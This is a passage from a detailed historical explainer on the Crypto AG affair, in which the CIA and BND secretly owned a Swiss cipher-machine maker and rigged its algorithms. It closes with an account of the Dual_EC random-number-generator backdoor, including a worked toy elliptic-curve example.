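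These simple equations do not work on the more complicated ciphers of real machines, so the toy register illustrates the principle but does not model any Crypto AG machine. No full description of the H-460's algorithm appears to have become public. Crypto Museum is still asking its readers for one, although a 1988 Cuban analysis of the machine survives in the files of the Stasi, the East German security service.

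The published descriptions of Peter Jenks's idea for rigging shift registers differ slightly. According to the Post, the keystream repeated often enough for the NSA's computers to find the pattern. Crypto Museum describes a sequence that looked random but was "more or less predictable". The algorithm may well have had both weaknesses.

### The H-460

The H-460 was Crypto AG's first machine with a shift-register cipher. Crypto Museum's *H-460* dates the NSA's algorithm to 1966, while the museum's general history gives 1965. The machine reached customers in 1970, although the Post puts its launch in 1967.

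The machine weighed 11.5 kilograms and had a 26-letter keyboard. As the clerk typed, it printed the message and the ciphertext side by side on a paper strip and cut the strip in two. The clerk set a five-letter message key and a 25-letter basic key. Setting the basic key required turning a physical key in a lock.

The basic key alone allows 26²⁵ settings, a 36-digit number, which is too many for any computer to try. But a codebreaker who can calculate the key from a weakness in the algorithm does not need to try them all, as in the toy register example. A customer who judged the machine by its number of keys would have thought it safe even if it had such a weakness.

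The first H-460s did not work. Crypto AG's engineers had almost no experience with electronics, and Hagelin had done most of the earlier design work himself. The cipher unit held five circuit boards, each replacing one wheel of the older machines, and vibration or a change in temperature could disrupt the boards. The Italian army ordered 280 machines and returned all of the first 82.

ZfCh then hired Siemens to help with a redesign. The new version, released in 1972, had three boards with no moving parts, and a nine-volt battery preserved the key when the power was off. The NSA supplied a stronger algorithm in 1977, after customers complained, and Crypto AG wired it differently for each country. This stopped neighbouring countries with the same model from reading each other's messages, but the NSA could still read them all, though with more effort.

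In November 1972 the NSA refused to tell its German partner, ZfCh, how to break the H-460 or its teleprinter version, the T-450. The NSA's Frank Raven did not want to discuss anything from before the purchase of the company. In the spring of 1973 he agreed to talk informally, provided that nobody wrote anything down.

### The HC-500 series

By 1973 Crypto AG's engineers had been working on a successor for three years without producing one, and the agencies took over the project. The NSA's estimate that it could design the machine in six months was too optimistic, and in mid-1974 the partners brought in Motorola.

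Intercom approached Motorola's chief executive, Bob Galvin, and told him that the CIA and the NSA were providing the designs, but let him believe that Siemens owned Crypto AG. Motorola could keep any technology that came out of the work, and the American government promised to cover the company's losses.

Motorola's engineers put the NSA's algorithm into software running on the company's own 6800 microprocessor. They believed nobody had built a cipher machine this way before. In the H-460 the cipher was built from wires and circuits, but in the new series it was mostly a program stored in memory chips. A technician could change the algorithm, and with it the backdoor, by replacing only a few chips.

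The first model, the HC-570, was a desktop machine that went on sale in early 1977. It was expensive and difficult to build, few customers ordered it, and Crypto AG began to lose money. The other models sold much better. Siemens developed the portable HC-520 in a hurry because Crypto AG's Swiss rival Gretag had just announced a small machine. Crypto AG made the HC-550 by bolting a cipher unit to the bottom of a Siemens teleprinter, and it became one of Crypto AG's most profitable products. The HC-530 fitted in a briefcase and sent messages over a telephone line.

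Crypto AG had sold more than 1,700 machines from the series by February 1979. Jenks had designed their algorithm to last at least twenty years, but within two years a company engineer found the known-plaintext attack that needed only 100 characters. The NSA made a temporary repair that year, and in 1981 Widman replaced it with his own algorithm. According to Crypto Museum, the new algorithm withstood advanced known-plaintext attacks but was still "just as exploitable as before" to the agencies. This was a step towards an exclusive backdoor, though the cipher had no secret key to keep out other capable codebreakers.

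### What the machines yielded

Crypto AG's sales rose from 15 million Swiss francs in 1970 to more than 51 million in 1975. In 1981 its largest customer was Saudi Arabia, followed by Iran, Italy, Indonesia, Iraq, Libya, Jordan and South Korea. Crypto Museum, drawing on the agencies' own histories, gives several figures for how much of the traffic the NSA could read.

| Date | Traffic | Share that the NSA could read |
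|---|---|---|
| 1977 | All intercepted cipher messages | 57% |
| 1977 | The same messages, if the agencies had not controlled Crypto AG (estimate) | 29% or less |
| About 1980 | Older mechanical Hagelin machines, such as the M-209 and the C-52 | 82% |
| About 1980 | CX-52 | 50% |
| About 1980 | Electronic machines with American or German algorithms | 96% |
| About 1980 | New Gretag machines | 7% |

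If the estimate for 1977 is right, control of Crypto AG gave the agencies about half of what they read that year. The similar 40 percent share for parts of the 1980s comes from the Post's original report, *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020). If Gizmodo Australia's figure of 90 percent for the BND is right, the Germans depended on the company far more than the Americans did.

Gretag sold to many of the same governments as Crypto AG, and no intelligence service had rigged its machines. The gap between 7 and 96 percent is therefore the best evidence that the NSA owed its success to the rigged designs and not just to good codebreaking. The comparison is rough because one firm's customers may have used their machines more carefully than the other's, but that could hardly explain so large a gap. The CX-52 falls in between at 50 percent, as expected of a machine that was strong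 only with good settings, though some of that traffic may have come from the rigged CX-52M.

Because of the backdoor, customers who replaced a C-52 pin-wheel machine with a modern electronic one from Crypto AG made their messages easier to break. Electronic ciphers would otherwise have been much harder to break than those of the older machines.

Iran was the most productive target, but the sources disagree about how productive. According to Crypto Museum, the agencies decrypted 19,000 Iranian messages in 1988 alone, or about 52 a day. The Post reports slightly more than 19,000 intercepted messages over the whole Iran-Iraq war, from 1980 to 1988, or six or seven a day. Both say the agencies decrypted 80 to 90 percent of Iran's traffic, and the Post adds that this share would probably have fallen to single digits if Iran had used other machines.

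Some of this traffic was useful in negotiations. In 1978 the NSA read the Egyptian president's messages to Cairo while he was at Camp David for peace talks with Israel. After Iranian militants took 52 Americans hostage in 1979, the United States negotiated through Algeria, which also used Crypto AG machines. President Carter often called the NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, to ask how Tehran was reacting. Inman told the Post that the agency could answer about 85 percent of the time.

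When American troops invaded Panama in 1989, the Vatican's messages revealed that Panama's leader, Manuel Noriega, was hiding in the papal embassy. Dover and Aldrich warn that such episodes can obscure the operation's larger effect on everyday economic, political and military relations. They also say the operation gave an indirect view of the Soviet Union, whose own ciphers were hard to break.

Accounts differ on how Britain read Argentina's encrypted messages during the Falklands War of 1982. According to the CIA history, the United States passed intelligence from Argentina's machines to Britain. Crypto Museum maintains that the NSA refused to help and that the Dutch navy taught the British codebreakers at GCHQ how to break the ciphers. If Crypto Museum is right, Britain's help came from a service that had no share in Crypto AG.

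Neither agency's history contains much about what Crypto AG's owners knew of its customers' crimes. Argentina's military government, which Dover and Aldrich say persecuted more than 30,000 people, used the machines during the persecution. The files contain few details of how anyone used the decrypts, so it's hard to tell whether the United States could have prevented any of these crimes.

### The quarrel over spying on allies

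The CIA and the BND disagreed from the beginning about which customers should get secure machines. According to Crypto Museum, they first agreed to supply them to all NATO members, Sweden and Switzerland. Dover and Aldrich describe a much narrower "Four Pillars Agreement", which protected only the United States, West Germany, Sweden and Switzerland, along with their banks. The narrower list may be what remained after the Americans prevailed.

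The NSA kept removing allies from the protected list, starting with Spain, Greece, Italy and Turkey. By the late 1980s, Portugal and Belgium were also targets. The BND wanted to keep making two versions of each algorithm so that allies could buy the secure one. One of its officials later complained that for the Americans "in the world of intelligence there were no friends".

The Americans had complaints too. They thought the Germans cared too much about profit and kept reminding them that this was an intelligence operation. The profits were important to the BND because its budget was small and it used them to pay for other operations.

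The partners shared the messages they intercepted, but each broke the ciphers on its own and kept the results to itself. The NSA had a large array of Cray supercomputers, while ZfCh had none until 1985 and relied on efficient programming. Crypto Museum reports that the Germans were just as successful, although the CIA never found out how much they could read.

Distrust grew in 1973, when the West Germans were furious to learn that the Americans had kept GCHQ informed of the operation without telling them. When GCHQ asked to join a few years later, the West German government vetoed the request. According to Dover and Aldrich, GCHQ's next director was horrified to discover in 1979 that Italy was a target.

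### Control of other manufacturers

Customers could buy from another company, so a rigged product was of limited use unless competing products were rigged too. Crypto Museum estimates that Crypto AG supplied 80 to 90 percent of the world market in the 1970s. To protect that position, the owners sometimes bribed officials. According to the BND history, a Crypto AG executive once travelled to Riyadh with ten Rolex watches in his luggage.

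The agencies also tried to stop other manufacturers from appearing. Dover and Aldrich describe an earlier NSA plan to let NATO countries build American and British cipher machines without paying for the designs. Allies with good machines would have little reason to develop their own. Most British ministries objected because Britain was earning money from its cipher equipment. GCHQ supported the plan because it feared that Britain would otherwise lose access to foreign ciphers and become a target itself, and it won the argument at a Treasury meeting in July 1962.

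Where firms did enter the market, intelligence officers visited them and offered help with algorithms and export licences in exchange for making their machines readable. The agencies' papers, as Crypto Museum summarises them, list fourteen companies under some form of control, including Philips, Siemens, Motorola, Rohde & Schwarz and the American firm Datotek. The BND placed an engineer at TST Timmann, a small company near Munich, and that engineer wrote the algorithms for several years.

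It isn't clear how useful this control was in every case. The list includes Mils Electronic, an Austrian firm that sold mainly unbreakable one-time systems, similar to the CX-52's random tapes. Crypto Museum thinks control of Mils probably affected only its other machines.

In the 1980s, Turkey wanted to order extra Aroflex machines, a secure model that Philips made for NATO, and use them for its diplomatic messages. The NSA worked with Philips and Dutch intelligence on a version that looked like a genuine Aroflex but contained a modified form of the weaker civilian model. This let the Americans keep reading Turkish diplomatic traffic, but the Germans no longer could.

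RanData, an Australian firm founded in 1984, was one of two companies on Crypto Museum's list that stayed outside the agencies' control. When Crypto AG was about to enter a joint venture with RanData in 1987, the CIA found that Australian intelligence could not read messages encrypted with RanData's equipment and ordered Wagner to cancel the deal.

Gretag was a much greater danger. Its founder, Edgar Gretener, had briefly worked with Hagelin and refused to cooperate with the Americans. After he died in 1958, the Swiss chemical group that became Ciba-Geigy took over the firm and would not give up a profitable business. Gretag sold secure machines in the same countries as Crypto AG. When Libya bought them and other customers threatened to follow, Crypto AG cut its prices, and the agencies spread damaging stories about Gretag.

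The agencies got their chance in the early 1990s, when Gretag's profits were falling. The American telephone company AT&T bought the firm in 1991 at the CIA's urging. According to Crypto Museum, the Americans wanted to control the equipment banks used to encrypt payment messages on the SWIFT network. But Gretag had just sold that part of its business to Omnisec, a new Swiss company that the CIA owned without AT&T's or Gretag's knowledge.

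After the parliamentary inquiry found that a second Swiss company had sold rigged equipment, the Swiss broadcaster SRF identified it as Omnisec in November 2020. The Post's sources describe a second encryption firm that the CIA secretly bought, but they don't name it, and they place the purchase after the BND left Crypto AG. If that firm was Omnisec, one of the two accounts has the date wrong.

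## 1974–2020: Who found the weaknesses, why most customers stayed, and how the operation ended

Governments could still study the machines they already owned, even with other manufacturers under control. According to Crypto Museum, Austria, Yugoslavia, Italy, Egypt, Syria and Argentina all found weaknesses in Crypto AG ciphers between 1974 and 1979, and the company's own engineers found more. Each discovery required a replacement cipher.

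| Date | Machine | Who found the weakness | Who designed the replacement | Could the NSA read the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | MCC-314 | Austria and Yugoslavia | Peter Frutiger, Crypto AG | Unclear |
| 1976 | CSE-280 | Syria | Frutiger | No |
| 1976–77 | H-460 | Italy and Egypt | Dave Frasier, NSA | Yes, with much more effort |
| 1978 | T-450 | Egypt | Frasier | Yes, with more computing power |
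| 1978 | MCC-314 | Yugoslavia | Crypto AG engineers | Unclear |
| 1979 | HC-500 series | Jürg Spörndli of Crypto AG, then the Argentine navy | Frasier | Yes, with considerably more effort |
| 1981 | HC-500 series | Kjell-Ove Widman, Crypto AG | Widman | Yes |

Whenever the NSA designed the replacement, it could still read the machine. When a Crypto AG engineer repaired Syria's machines, it could not.

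### What the customers found

The MCC-314 was a bulk encryptor, a device that scrambles all the traffic on a link at once. The German cipher authority, ZfCh, gave it a readable algorithm in about 1967. After the Austrians and Yugoslavs discovered the weakness in 1974, Frutiger, the head of research at Crypto AG, corrected it. Either his correction was incomplete or it did not reach every machine, because in November 1978 the Yugoslavs showed two visitors from Crypto AG how to break the MCC-314. Neither visitor knew who owned the company. The following month, two NSA employees flew to Frankfurt with their own fix and learned that Crypto AG's engineers had already given the customer a different fix. Crypto Museum describes the NSA's reaction as shock, so the engineers' version was probably harder to read or even secure.

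The H-460 was a larger problem because many more customers used it. When the Italians and Egyptians demanded an explanation in 1976, the chief executive, Heinz Wagner, calmed them and had the machines sent back to the factory, where the company installed a different version of Frasier's stronger algorithm for each country. Crypto Museum, which owns one of the refitted machines, describes its cipher board as a maze of hand-laid wires that is very hard to trace, and a customer would have had to trace them to check the repair.

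Egypt complained again in the autumn of 1978, this time about the T-450, the teleprinter version of the H-460. Frasier designed a replacement that was stronger but still breakable. Meanwhile Spörndli, an engineer who knew nothing about the owners, had worked out changes that made the machine unbreakable. Managers had to justify to the people behind the stronger design why they were choosing the weaker one. After an internal crisis, the Egyptians received Frasier's version.

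In February 1979 Spörndli found the known-plaintext attack on the HC-500 series, probably after attending a seminar by the American cryptographer Martin Hellman. The News International's *The intelligence coup of the century-6*, another part of the reprinted Washington Post investigation, also credits his colleague Mengia Caflisch. The two had traced how each of the cipher's internal operations depended on the one before.

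The attack was theoretical until June, when the Argentine navy found the weakness too and summoned Wagner to Buenos Aires. According to the CIA history quoted in *Thailand among countries targeted in CIA-Crypto espionage* (Miller and Mueller, 2020), he was "frightened almost out of his wits", because Argentina's military government was known for throwing its opponents out of aircraft. Wagner offered Frasier's repair, and the Argentines accepted it on condition that Crypto AG did not warn its other Latin American customers, because they wanted to use the weakness against their neighbours.

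### Engineers who repaired too much

Crypto AG's engineers were more dangerous to the operation than any one customer, because they had the full designs and could fix a machine's weaknesses for everyone who owned that model. Many of them grew suspicious when managers replaced their algorithms with weaker ones from outside the company.

Frutiger is the most disputed case. Crypto Museum, which draws on the CIA history, writes that he tried to correct any weak algorithm he came across and that the CIA considered him disloyal. Syria was a high-value target, and in late 1976 the NSA discovered that he had given its army a secure cipher for its CSE-280 voice encryptors. Wagner dismissed him on 10 March 1977. The NSA and the CIA opposed the dismissal because they thought he would be angry and a greater risk outside the company than inside it. The NSA tried to find him another job without his knowledge.

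Frutiger gave a different account to the Swiss newspaper NZZ am Sonntag in February 2020. He said that he had known about the operation all along, had actively cooperated with the CIA and the NSA, and had then resigned because his conscience no longer allowed him to help rig the machines.

Both accounts may be partly true. The minutes of the 1975 Motorola meeting show Frutiger alongside NSA and CIA representatives, which supports his claim that he knew. But he probably would not have cut the NSA off from Syria if he had still been cooperating willingly. He may have helped for a time and then turned against the work, which would also explain why he later secretly filed charges against Crypto AG. The CIA's account of his departure has more detail, including a date and the agencies' objections, but the CIA had a reason to portray him as a disgruntled employee.

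Caflisch arrived in early 1978, a year after Frutiger left. The NSA had warned that she was "too bright to remain unwitting", but Wagner hired her anyway. She found weaknesses in several products, including the NSA's repaired version of the HC-500 algorithm. She also started to design ciphers the NSA could not break, and one of these went into a data encryptor, the HC-740. By the time the NSA found out, it was too late to stop the first 50 units. The owners let the sales go ahead because the buyers were banks, which were not intelligence targets.

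The NSA could not keep responding to such discoveries for long. By mid-1979 Peter Jenks had left the agency and Frasier had died, leaving it without its two main designers for Crypto AG. Crypto AG's owners had trouble finding a new head of research who could keep the secret. The first to stay for any length of time, an engineer from Siemens, could not cope with angry customers and suspicious colleagues. He began to drink heavily and lost his job after a traffic accident. His successor, also from Siemens, was better organised but no better at designing hidden weaknesses.

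Spörndli stayed for 16 years. After the disclosure, he said of his work there, "And then you realize that you cheated these clients." He was speaking to the Post's reporters, whose article The News International reprinted.

### How Widman kept customers

Widman, the Swedish mathematics professor who joined as scientific adviser, had the mathematical knowledge that the heads of research lacked. He insisted on sharing the company's technical secrets with FRA, the Swedish signals intelligence service that had helped recruit him, and he refused when he did not want to make a readable machine for a particular customer.

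One of Widman's tasks was to make the weaknesses look like honest mistakes if anyone found them. The four-cell register described earlier shows how small such a mistake can be. When its first and second cells feed the new bit, it produces fifteen bits before repeating. If the designer connects the first and third cells instead, the key 1000 produces only six bits, 100010, before repeating. An engineer who noticed this could not tell whether somebody had moved the wire deliberately or by accident. But a six-bit cycle would fail any statistical test, so Widman had to find flaws that were just as easy to excuse and much harder to notice.

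He could also admit to old flaws without exposing the new ones. He openly discussed the weaknesses of the HC-500 series with customers, explained that its algorithm predated him, and offered them his own. The explanation was true, and his algorithm did resist the attack they knew about.

When Chile complained, Widman feared that its codebreakers were close to breaking the country's own HC-500 machines. The Chileans threatened to buy from the American firm Datotek. Widman replied that Datotek would never get an export licence, and he could be confident of this because the NSA had a say in approving such licences. He also promised Chile its own algorithm, and the Chileans stayed with Crypto AG.

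Widman's most difficult case was Argentina after the Falklands War of 1982. The Argentines learned that American and British intelligence had broken their systems, and they summoned him to Buenos Aires. They had been using digital HC-500 machines and two analogue voice scramblers, one from Datotek and one from Crypto AG. Analogue scramblers were notoriously insecure. Widman said that the leak must have come from them and that nobody had broken the HC-500. After a long debate the Argentines accepted this and continued to buy from Crypto AG.

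When he questioned Egypt's experts about their complaints, they criticised features that had nothing to do with security, so he concluded that they were guessing. But they remained suspicious, and Egypt eventually switched to Mils Electronic, an Austrian company that Western intelligence also controlled to some extent.

### Who else could read the machines

Widman's reassurances to customers could not stop other codebreakers from exploiting the same flaws. Cuba could probably break at least some H-460 traffic from 1984, and in July 1988 it gave its analysis and decryption software to the Stasi, the East German security service. The Italian army, part of NATO, had bought the H-460 too, though its version had its own wiring. Crypto Museum does not identify whose messages the Cubans read, but the case shows how a weakness the NSA built for itself could help a communist state.

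The BND also passed the designs on deliberately. *Maximator* (Jacobs, 2020) describes a secret alliance that Denmark, Sweden and West Germany started in 1976. The Netherlands joined in 1978 and France in 1985. In 1979 the members named the alliance Maximator, after the Bavarian beer they were drinking. They exchanged intercepted messages, and the BND told its partners how the algorithms in Crypto AG's machines worked, but did not tell them that it owned half the company.

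The members occasionally shared keys but did not normally exchange solutions, the methods for breaking a cipher. Each was supposed to do its own decryption so that no partner could feed it invented messages. Even so, the Dutch navy's small codebreaking centre, TIVC, claims to have read the traffic of almost 75 countries. A capable service that knew the algorithm could therefore often work out the solution itself.

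According to Jacobs, TIVC and its partners commonly used correlation attacks on shift registers. For example, suppose a cipher has three registers, and each keystream bit takes the value that at least two of them produce. The keystream contains about as many ones as zeros and can run for a very long time before repeating. Yet it matches any one register's output three times out of four, because it differs from that register only when both other registers do.

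A codebreaker who has recovered a few hundred bits of the keystream can therefore attack the registers one at a time. For each possible starting position of the first register, the codebreaker counts how often its output matches the keystream. A wrong position matches about half the time, and the right one about three quarters of the time. A register with 20 cells has 2²⁰, or about a million, starting positions, so all three take about three million trials. Without this shortcut, the codebreaker would have to test every combination:

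2²⁰ × 2²⁰ × 2²⁰ = 2⁶⁰, or more than a billion billion.

No published source shows that a Crypto AG machine combined its registers in exactly this way. But academic cryptographers began publishing correlation attacks only in the 1980s, and Jacobs writes that such attacks were already common among intelligence services by the end of that decade. Before the attacks became public, a company could have sold a cipher with this kind of flaw, and most outside experts would have seen only a balanced keystream with a long cycle.

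The Dutch also gave Britain only the algorithm during the Falklands War. GCHQ had neglected Argentina and could not read its Crypto AG traffic when the war began. According to a Dutch source whom Jacobs describes as directly involved, a TIVC specialist travelled to Britain and explained how the HC-500 machines worked, and GCHQ then had to work out for itself how to break them. One BND veteran was certain that the British got their method from the Americans. Jacobs suggests that GCHQ may have asked both countries and that the Dutch answered first.

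During the war the Argentines realised that somebody was reading their messages, most likely because the British MP Ted Rowlands had said so in the House of Commons. They could not replace all their machines quickly, so they began changing their keys every hour instead of every three days. Each key then covered about one seventy-second as much text, which made the attack much harder, although the algorithm was unchanged.

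A weakness was harder for others to exploit if it required special equipment. TIVC had helped Philips to design the weakened civilian version of its Aroflex machine, which insiders called Beroflex. Breaking it could mean solving 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, systems of equations, each with 150 equations and about 110 unknowns. Philips built a chip for this purpose that took 150 steps for each system and made a million steps a second:

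150 × 16,777,216 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ 2,517 seconds, or about 42 minutes.

No ordinary computer of the time could do this, so even the NSA and ZfCh had to buy the Dutch device. This came closer to an exclusive backdoor than anything in the HC-500 series, but the protection lasted only until ordinary computers became fast enough.

### The arrest of Hans Bühler

On 14 March 1992, Hans Bühler, one of Crypto AG's leading salesmen, flew to Tehran for a planned six-day trip. The Iranian authorities arrested him and three other people and accused them of spying, bribery, illegal contacts and drinking alcohol.

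Iran had doubted its machines for some time and had questioned Bühler before, including after the 1986 bombing of a West Berlin discotheque, when the American government revealed that it had evidence against Libya. According to Miller and Mueller, the CIA files show that Iran had become convinced its machines were compromised and interrogated Bühler about them for nine months. Crypto Museum notes that the charges did not mention rigged equipment. It reports that the CIA later saw the arrest as Iran's way to gain a bargaining chip, because Switzerland was holding an Iranian suspected of murdering the former prime minister Shapour Bakhtiar in Paris. Iran could have wanted both a hostage and information.

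A BND document from 2009 connects Iran's distrust to the Bakhtiar case in another way. According to it, the Americans gave France proof of Iran's guilt from messages encrypted on Crypto AG machines. But a Dutch intelligence source told Jacobs that Iran had encrypted those messages by hand. If so, the messages gave Iran no good reason to suspect the machines.

Bühler knew nothing about the rigging or the owners, but the CIA was not sure of this and worried about what he might say. Iran set his bail at $1 million, which the company could not afford. The BND was willing to provide the money if the CIA paid half. The CIA agreed on 6 October, but the White House overruled it the next day because the United States did not pay ransoms. The BND paid the full amount and for years tried without success to recover the CIA's share.

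Bühler returned to Switzerland in January 1993, traumatised and convinced that the company had not done enough to free him. He started asking colleagues about the machines, and in March the company dismissed him, although its owners had wanted to keep a potential critic on the payroll, as they had with Frutiger. Bühler soon contacted Frutiger.

The Swiss federal police investigated Frutiger's charges several times. They questioned members of the board, had the machines examined and found no evidence of rigging, a result that could reassure customers. But according to the parliamentary inquiry of 2020, Swiss foreign intelligence knew at about the same time who owned the company and was using that knowledge to read messages itself.

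In March 1994 Bühler said on Swiss and Austrian television that the BND, not Siemens, was behind Crypto AG. The journalist Res Strehle published a book about the case the same year. The company's lawyers sued Bühler, with the CIA's approval. According to Miller and Mueller, the plan was to draw out the case until he was exhausted and agreed to settle. The settlement required him to state that his accusations were baseless and to pay 100,000 Swiss francs for each further comment to the press.

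In December 1995 the Baltimore Sun published the evidence from the Motorola minutes and named Nora Mackebee of the NSA. Michael Grupe, who had succeeded Wagner as chief executive, blamed "disgruntled employees" and called the rest "pure invention". In 1996 the German magazine Der Spiegel quoted a former employee, probably Frutiger, under a false name. He confirmed Mackebee's visits and said that ZfCh had supplied the algorithms for the company's voice encryptors. By then the press had published the main facts that the CIA and BND histories later confirmed, except that the CIA owned half the company.

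### The BND leaves

Bühler's case brought out disagreements that had existed since 1970. The BND had paid the bail and feared that Germany would be exposed. It also disliked helping the Americans spy on its European partners, and the company no longer made the profits that had paid for other German operations. In May 1993, the BND's president told CIA director James Woolsey that the relationship had to change. The CIA had expected this and was already planning to buy out the Germans.

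The two services signed an agreement that December. The CIA paid $12 million in advance and the balance on 30 June 1994, after a valuation of $17.1 million. It became the only owner that day. Many BND officers could not understand why their government had given up the operation.

The agreement entitled the BND to continue receiving intelligence from the machines. The CIA maintains that it honored the agreement, but a BND officer remembered that the Americans "improved" some of the algorithms so that the Germans could no longer read the messages, and that the BND kept its ability to read them only with Swedish help. If he was right, the CIA was trying to make access more exclusive just as the BND was leaving the partnership.

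Widman left in January 1995, as he had planned for several years. He had thought shared ownership helped the two agencies keep each other honest, and he was uneasy about what a single owner would do.

### Why customers kept buying

By 1996 public information was enough to make a government suspect Crypto AG, and several governments had broken its ciphers themselves. Yet even Iran seems to have remained a customer. Iran's foreign minister told the Post's reporters in 2020 that sales had ended about twenty years earlier, when Western sanctions forced the company to stop. It's hard to tell how many other customers the press reports drove away, because the company was already losing orders for other reasons.

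Customers stayed partly because they were poorer and less expert than the agencies they faced. Many states could not analyse a cipher at all. Italy, Egypt, Yugoslavia and Argentina had enough skill to find real weaknesses, but they could not judge whether the repair was secure. A customer who had found one attack could check that it no longer worked on the new chips, but ruling out every other attack would have required codebreakers as good as those who designed the repair. The Argentine navy could therefore find a real weakness in its machine in 1979 and still accept a machine that the NSA could read.

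Many customers also stayed because they had no better supplier. Western services controlled most of the other manufacturers and could influence export licences, as Chile discovered. But this is only part of the explanation, because Gretag offered secure machines throughout the 1970s and 1980s, and Libya bought them. Crypto AG lost most of its business in Iraq when Saddam Hussein insisted on domestic production. These governments left once they had an alternative they trusted more, without waiting for proof.

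Another explanation is that many customers worried more about their neighbours than about the United States. According to the CIA history, which Miller and Mueller quote, the Latin American governments cared most about "intramural contests in their own backyards". The H-460 repair met this concern by giving each country a separate version. A state that mainly wanted to hide its messages from its neighbours could be reasonably satisfied with a machine whose messages only a few foreign services could read.

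The NSA's ability to supply a new algorithm within months seems to have mattered more than any one person. The company survived the Italian, Egyptian and Argentine complaints of 1976 to 1979 before Widman took up his work. Wagner handled them with charm and Frasier's designs, though he had no mathematical expertise. Widman's talent certainly helped, above all in Argentina after the war. He made the NSA's ability to supply new algorithms last longer, because his repairs came from inside the company and he could defend them to other mathematicians.

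Customers also had reason to doubt the accusations, which came mostly from former employees with a grievance, and the police had found nothing. In 1998 the journalist Wayne Madsen wrote that the machines sent the key with the message, which was true of only one model. A customer who tested this claim on an H-460 or an HC-500 would have found no key in the ciphertext and might have dismissed the rest of the story too. For a government with thousands of machines and trained clerks, doubt was probably enough reason to put off an expensive replacement.

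### Decline and liquidation

Crypto AG's business was shrinking well before the press reports. In 1987 the company failed to make a profit for the first time, and more governments were developing their own equipment. Its attempt to enter the commercial market through a joint venture, InfoGuard, lost money. After the Soviet Union collapsed, some Eastern European governments that no longer wanted Soviet machines became customers, but this did not reverse the decline.

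Research into cryptography was also becoming public. In the 1970s, Hellman and others had invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first exchanging a secret key. This drew many mathematicians into the field. By the late 1980s, the NSA could see that it would keep getting harder to design an algorithm that the agency could break but that withstood academic scrutiny.

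Published standards caused a further problem for the owners. Anyone can study and program the Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its successor, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which the American standards institute adopted in 2001. A buyer can encrypt the same message with the same key on an independent system, and if the ciphertexts differ, at least one system does not follow the standard. Nobody could make this comparison with an HC-500, because only Crypto AG made its algorithm. A rigged product could still leak secrets in other ways, such as by generating predictable keys, but the seller could no longer hide the weakness in the cipher itself.

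As encryption moved into software, governments also needed expensive Swiss machines less. Their messages increasingly travelled over fibre-optic cables and through radio systems that were harder to intercept, so the NSA collected less traffic to decrypt.

The CIA could not easily fund the company either. Under American pressure, Switzerland had begun to take money laundering through its banks more seriously, and the CIA relied on the same kind of concealment to pay Crypto AG.

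Crypto AG sold its buildings in 2017. In January 2018 the Swedish entrepreneur Andreas Linde took over its international products and service contracts through a new firm, Crypto International. Three of Crypto AG's board members bought the Swiss business, which became CyOne. What remained of Crypto AG went into liquidation, and the company ceased to exist on 31 October 2019. A little over three months later, the Washington Post, ZDF and SRF revealed who had owned it.

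The disclosure did the most immediate damage to Linde's company. Switzerland suspended the company's export licence in February 2020, police raided its offices in March, and in July it announced that it would lay off 83 of its 85 employees. Crypto Museum believes that Linde may not have known about the CIA's involvement when he bought the products.

The Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee published its report that November. In a Cold War bunker for secret state documents, the committee had found a large set of government records of the affair that had at first seemed to no longer exist. According to Crypto Museum's summary of the report, the Swiss practically took the Germans' place after the BND left, though they never became co-owners. From 1993 at the latest, the Swiss government could no longer truthfully deny knowing about the operation.

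## 2004–2015: Dual_EC, a public standard with a secret key

Once buyers could check a cipher against a published standard such as AES, anyone who wanted to hide a weakness had to put it elsewhere in the system. The random-number generator was a good place because computers use it to make encryption keys that nobody should be able to guess. Someone who can predict its output knows the key and can read the message without breaking the cipher.

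Computers can collect only a little true randomness, from unpredictable events such as the timing of keystrokes. A fixed procedure called a pseudorandom number generator stretches it into a long series of numbers. The generator keeps a secret number called its state. When a program needs random bits, the generator calculates an output from the state and then replaces the state with a new one. Because the procedure is fixed, anyone who learns the state once can calculate every later output.

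The same generator also supplies numbers that are not secret. When a browser connects to a secure website, the two computers first send each other unencrypted random numbers, which helps make each connection unique. An eavesdropper therefore sees some of the generator's output. This is harmless as long as nobody can work out the generator's state from that output. With Dual_EC, anyone who knew one particular number could learn the next state from a single output.

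### How the algorithm works

Dual_EC does its arithmetic with points on an elliptic curve, the set of points (x, y) that satisfy an equation such as y² = x³ + 2x + 2. Two points can be added by a rule that always gives another point on the curve. Adding s copies of a point Q gives the multiple sQ. A computer can calculate sQ from s quickly, even when s has 77 digits, but on a large curve no known method recovers s from sQ in a practical amount of time.

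The standard specifies two points, P and Q. If the state is s, and x(...) means the x-coordinate of a point, each round of the generator has two steps:

- The output is x(sQ), without its first 16 bits.
- The next state is x(sP).

In the usual version the state has 256 bits and each output has 240. The output seems to give nothing away, because nobody can calculate s from sQ. But P is itself a multiple of Q, so there is a number d for which P = dQ. Someone who knows d can take an output, use the curve's equation to recover the point sQ, and multiply it by d:

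d × sQ = s × dQ = sP

The x-coordinate of sP is the next state. The holder of d never learns the old state s and doesn't need it.

### A worked example

A small curve shows the whole attack. Take y² = x³ + 2x + 2 modulo 17, which means that after every calculation we divide by 17 and keep the remainder. Let Q be (5,1). Its first nine multiples are:

| Q | 2Q | 3Q | 4Q | 5Q | 6Q | 7Q | 8Q | 9Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
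| (5,1) | (6,3) | (10,6) | (3,1) | (9,16) | (16,13) | (0,6) | (13,7) | (7,6) |

The multiples from 10Q to 18Q repeat the x-coordinates of Q to 9Q in reverse order, so 16Q has the same x-coordinate as 3Q. 19Q acts as zero, and the series starts again at 20Q.

Let the secret d be 3, so P = 3Q = (10,6), and let the generator's state be 2. To keep the example short, the generator doesn't cut any bits from its output. It outputs x(2Q), which is 6. Its next state is x(2P), which is 16 because 2P = 6Q = (16,13). Its next output will be x(16Q), which is 10.

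An eavesdropper who knows d sees only the first output, 6, and proceeds as follows:

1. With x = 6, the right side of the equation is 216 + 12 + 2 = 230, which leaves 9 when divided by 17. So y² = 9, and y can be 3 or 14. The eavesdropper picks the point (6,3).
2. Adding (6,3) to itself gives (3,1), and adding (6,3) again gives (16,13). This is the point multiplied by d, so the next state is 16.
3. The eavesdropper calculates x(16Q) and gets 10 before the generator has produced it.

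The other choice, (6,14), leads to (16,4), which has the same x-coordinate and so gives the same answer. The eavesdropper can now compute every later state and output of the generator. The next state is 7 and the third output is 0.

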